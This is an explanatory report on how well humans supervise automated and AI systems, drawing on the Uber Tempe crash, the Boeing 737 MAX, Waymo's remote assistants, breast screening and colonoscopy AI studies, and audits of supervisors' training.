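On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The table follows the timeline in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

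| Seconds before impact | The vehicle | The test driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Keeps changing the classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and discards her earlier positions each time | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency, but suppresses braking for one second and gives no alert | Looking down |
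| 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Starts to steer |

The driver made an omission error. Uber's engineers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so the software never correctly predicted the pedestrian's path. They had added the one-second delay because they feared false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision completely. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during autonomous driving. In simulations by Volvo, which made the car, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

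These decisions left the test driver as the main safeguard. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding. This driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. On an earlier lap of the same route, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

The driver had been through Uber's three-week training programme, which covered the system's limitations and included practice on a closed course with motorised dummies that imitated jaywalking pedestrians. Trainees had to pass a written test and a driving test, then work with a mentor. She had since completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had received an award for her performance. The NTSB concluded that licensing, experience and knowledge of the system were not factors in the crash. A permit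 like California's, which checks driving records and completed training, would therefore have addressed none of the causes.

Monitoring was much weaker. Uber had a camera on each driver, but managers rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 drivers who had broken the phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings before the crash. The 18 cases show that Uber knew some drivers were breaking the policy, but not how common phone use was, because the company did not check drivers at random.

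Until autumn 2017, Uber put two employees in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person, saying that a new tablet had simplified the recording and that the change would let it run more cars. The NTSB argued that the second employee had provided another pair of eyes and reminded the driver of her responsibilities. In Skitka's flight simulation, a second crew member did not reduce errors, so the extra pair of eyes may not have helped. The reminder seems more likely to have helped in Tempe, because a driver would probably not stream a show for 40 minutes with a colleague beside her.

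The NTSB described the driver's prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. Choosing to stream a show is worse than letting one's attention drift, but a company with 254 test drivers in one city should expect some of them to do it. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. This fits Green's warning that human oversight can shift blame onto front-line staff.

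When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it returned to two employees per car and limited the speed to 25 mph. A new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a manager when the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber also expanded its training and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two. The camera and the second employee address the cause of the crash more directly than the extra training.

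The NTSB made six recommendations. It asked the federal road safety regulator to require safety self-assessments from companies that test automated vehicles, and to check that their plans included adequate monitoring of drivers' attention. It asked Arizona to require permit applicants to explain how they would manage inattentive drivers, and to have experts review the applications before issuing permits. It also asked the association of state motor vehicle agencies to encourage other states to do the same, and Uber to finish setting up a safety management system. None of the six included an individual licence or examination for test drivers.

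The car recorded so much data that investigators could reconstruct this failure almost to the hundredth of a second. But they could not calculate how often Uber's drivers caught the system's mistakes, because there is no crash to investigate when a driver takes over successfully.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Tempe driver knew how to supervise her vehicle but wasn't watching the road. The pilots in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes were paying attention, but the first crew did not know that the system counteracting their inputs existed. The first crash, of a Lion Air flight in October 2018, killed 189 people. The second, of an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killed 157.

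The system, called MCAS, was conventional automation that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It relied on one sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave false readings. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual with the agreement of the FAA, the US aviation regulator. Pilots who already flew the previous 737 could qualify for the new one by taking a computer course, without using a simulator.

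Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the symptoms of an MCAS fault within seconds and switch off the motor moving the tail surface. In a separate 2019 report, the NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests had omitted the other warnings a faulty sensor would trigger. On the accident flights, the pilots had to interpret a shaking control column and conflicting speed and altitude readings while the nose kept dropping. The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times without identifying the cause.

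A different crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft the day before. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they eventually switched off the motor and landed safely. Pilots who had never heard of MCAS could therefore solve the problem, but Boeing could not count on every crew to do so under pressure.

Telling pilots about the fault was still not enough. By March 2019 Boeing and the FAA had publicised the procedure, and the Ethiopian crew switched off the motor, but they were flying too fast to move the tail surface by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the first crew lacked epistemic access, while the Ethiopian crew had more of it but lacked causal power.

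Every pilot involved held a licence covering general flying skill and the type of aircraft, but the licence gave no assurance that the holder could recognise an MCAS failure. Before the aircraft could return to service, the FAA required Boeing to redesign MCAS and pilots to train on the fault in a simulator.

### Waymo's remote assistants

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waited in the road for an answer.

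The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. The surge also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for emergency services.

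Waymo has not published how many requests its assistants received or how long the cars waited. If about 70 assistants were on duty, as in February 2026, all of them were free to help San Francisco, and each request took 30 seconds, then one request from each of 1,500 cars would have taken nearly 11 minutes to clear. The real wait could have been much longer, because the assistants also served other cities and a car might send another request at the next junction.

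Even an assistant who answers every question correctly can't help a car still waiting in such a queue. Certifying individuals does not test whether a company has enough staff, though a regulator that licenses the company, as the UK's will, could check this. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff who handled each car separately might have struggled to clear the jam even with more time.

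Waymo's main technical response was to give the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". If this information helps a car tell safe junctions from dangerous ones, it improves the car's sensitivity. If Waymo mainly let cars tolerate more doubt before asking for help, it shifted the criterion, and the queue is shorter because humans check fewer decisions. To tell which happened, outsiders would need to know how often cars made mistakes with and without confirmation.

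Such figures are hard to obtain. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to give its ratio of remote staff to cars or say how long its vehicles had blocked traffic. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that all seven companies it questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (Axios, 2026) reports that Markey then asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate. Pho (2026), in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, describes further stalls in San Francisco after the blackout, most notoriously on 4 July, and a congressman's proposal for federal standards to stop robotaxis from obstructing emergency crews.

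A remote assistant can also answer promptly and be wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes the school bus incident that the senator's staff cited. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", although the bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out. The car then drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt.

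The car was right to stop at first, but the assistant's wrong answer led it to pass the bus. The assistant worked in Michigan, so the incident does little to support the senator's concern about overseas staff. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, which suggests that having a driving licence doesn't guarantee that someone will recognise a stopped school bus or obey the law. The NTSB has not yet determined why the assistant gave the wrong answer, and one error isn't enough to judge how accurate Waymo's assistants usually are.

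### Breast screening in Sweden

Some deployed systems perform much better overall than these cases might suggest. In a Swedish trial called MASAI, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, a program gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on higher-risk images. Two radiologists read the examinations with the highest score, and one read the rest.

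Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Of the cancers found at screening or before the next screening was due, radiologists with AI detected 338 of 420 (80.5%) and those without AI detected 262 of 355 (73.8%). Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, so the AI group did not detect more cancers just by being more willing to recall women for tests. The d′ for detecting cancer was about 3.0 with AI and 2.8 without. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI also cut the number of readings by 44%.

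The difference in detection rates may somewhat overstate the benefit. Finding more slow-growing cancers, some of which might never have caused harm, raises the detection rate even if radiologists miss just as many dangerous ones. Cancers that appeared between screenings are a better guide to what radiologists missed. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. Even so, the trial is strong evidence that one radiologist with AI can safely replace two in most cases.

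It is weaker evidence that radiologists are good at supervising AI. The 80.5% combines cancers that the program flagged with any that a radiologist found despite a low score, and the 82 missed cancers may include some that the program flagged and a radiologist dismissed. To measure how well its radiologists catch the program's errors, a hospital would have to count these cases separately. If radiologists rarely correct the program, its good results could hide poor supervision until an update made the program less accurate.

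### Catching errors at a child welfare hotline

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) could make this kind of comparison in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* because a deployed tool malfunctioned. Staff at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see a risk score calculated from county records when they decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores, and the researchers later worked out what the scores should have been.

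Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a manager's approval. They did not know about the fault, so general suspicion of the tool can't explain the difference. They could, however, read the caller's allegations and look up the family's records themselves. The finding is a counterexample to the claim that people cannot catch an algorithm's errors at work, though it probably depends on staff having independent evidence.

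### Endoscopists in Poland

Even if AI improves results today, it may weaken the skills that supervisors need when it fails, as Bainbridge (1983) predicted of automation. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help detect polyps during colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those they performed without it in the three months after.

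Before they began using AI, endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that continuous exposure to AI made the endoscopists less focused and less motivated when they worked without it.

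Critics have proposed other causes. The study was observational, and the patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. The centres also performed many more colonoscopies after introducing AI, 1,382 compared with 795, so endoscopists may have been more tired or rushed. The detection rate in the later colonoscopies with AI was 25.3%, also below the original rate without it. AI may have partly made up for a loss of skill, but the figure also fits a general change in patients or workload.

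Three months is a short time for experts who have performed thousands of colonoscopies to lose a skill. They may instead have changed a habit, such as how carefully they scan the screen when no box appears to guide them. A reminder or regular sessions without AI might restore a habit quickly, while a lost skill would need retraining. A trial that randomly assigned some endoscopists to work without AI for several months could measure the effect much more reliably.

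### Who receives training

Audits suggest that many supervisors start work with no specific training. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, examined seven law enforcement agencies that used commercial face recognition services. These services return possible matches, which an employee has to judge.

All seven agencies began using the services without requiring staff to train in face recognition. Staff at the agencies with available data made about 60,000 searches while training was not required. At the FBI, only 10 of the 196 people with access to one service had completed the bureau's training. By April 2023, two of the seven agencies had introduced a requirement. The GAO recommended that others do the same and repeated its findings in testimony in March 2024.

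The audit is reliable evidence of what the agencies required, because the GAO could inspect their policies and records. The GAO did not test whether the 10 trained FBI employees rejected more false matches than the other 186. People vary widely in how well they compare faces, as the tests described earlier show, so a course might make less difference than choosing people who are good at it.

Surveys of other professions also found gaps in training and guidance. In Elsevier's *Clinician of the Future 2025*, a survey of more than 2,000 doctors and nurses worldwide, 48% had used AI for work but only about 30% thought their institution provided adequate training. Bright and colleagues surveyed 938 British public service workers for *Generative AI is Already Widespread in the Public Sector* (2024). Of those who used generative AI or knew of its use in their work, most trusted the output, but only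 32% felt their workplace had clear guidance.

These figures describe AI use in general, and many respondents were not formally supervising a system. People who say they lack training may also be more cautious than those who are satisfied with a poor course. The surveys are good evidence that adoption has outpaced training, but they can't show how many errors better training would prevent.

### What supervisors ask for

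In Faas and colleagues' grading workshops, participants first wanted to know what their job was. One said the familiar layout had brought back old grading habits. Two groups therefore designed a screen with no "accept" or "reject" button for each answer, to discourage people from redoing the AI's work.

They also wanted to know where the AI was weak. Three of the four groups asked for confidence scores, and one participant would have started with the answers where the AI's confidence was lowest. Other ideas included accuracy figures, explanations and highlighting the parts of an answer that had determined the grade. If confidence scores are well calibrated, checking the lowest-confidence grades first should catch more errors in the same time. If the wrong grades have high confidence scores, however, the supervisor would check them last.

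Motivation was another concern. Some participants felt bored, tired or useless, and others felt guilty about taking points away from students. One participant looked for students whom the AI had wrongly failed, and had a better experience because the work seemed to matter. Participants also wanted contact with other supervisors, and one group invented a "Board of Shame" for sharing strange answers. Comparing these answers could also reveal patterns that no single supervisor would notice.

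Some requests could make supervision worse. Two groups wanted the AI to have a human-like or playful character, which Faas and colleagues warn may increase bias. One participant felt safer because the AI shared responsibility for the grade, which could easily encourage someone to accept a doubtful output. No one has tested whether any of the designs helps people find errors.

Specialists can also misinterpret a tool's output. Kaur and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied how data scientists use two common tools that show how much each feature contributes to a model's predictions. They first observed 11 data scientists working with a model that predicted income. The researchers had planted faults in its data, such as replacing missing ages with the average age, 38, which produced a strange spike at 38 in the tool's chart of how age affected income.

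The spike was a good clue, but some participants invented reasons why people might earn more at exactly that age. Others took the chart's existence as a sign that the model was sound. In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed, yet many were willing to rely on them to judge whether a model was ready for use. These people had evidence of the fault and did not act on it, like the auditing agent that ignored a useful clue in AuditBench. The study used short tasks at one technology company, so people who use the tools daily on their own models may do better.

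### Whether supervisors receive explanations and use them

Few front-line supervisors in these cases had an explanation tool. The tablet in Uber's car showed the route and the vehicle's movement, but the driver received no warning that the software kept reclassifying the pedestrian. Waymo's assistant could tell from the question about the school bus exactly what the car's software was uncertain about, but still had to interpret the scene. The marks in the Swedish trial showed radiologists where to look without explaining why an area was suspicious.

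Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at companies and other organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020). Most explanation tools in use served engineers debugging models, and few reached the people affected by the models' decisions. The interviews predate today's language models, which can give any user a written rationale, so explanations are probably far more common now. No comparable study has measured how often supervisors read these rationales or whether reading them improves their interventions.

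*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) is the best account of how professionals cope without explanations. The researchers observed radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital, who used AI to diagnose lung cancer, diagnose breast cancer or estimate children's bone age. None of the tools explained its results, and radiologists in all three departments became more uncertain when a result differed from their own view.

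Only the lung specialists regularly worked through such disagreements. They formed their own opinion first, then re-examined the image to see what the AI might have responded to, and sometimes changed their minds. In the other two departments, radiologists tended to ignore the AI's result or accept it without resolving the difference. The researchers did not measure which approach caught more errors. But the lung specialists' routine required time to look again and an image that could settle the question, and an explanation tool would supply neither.
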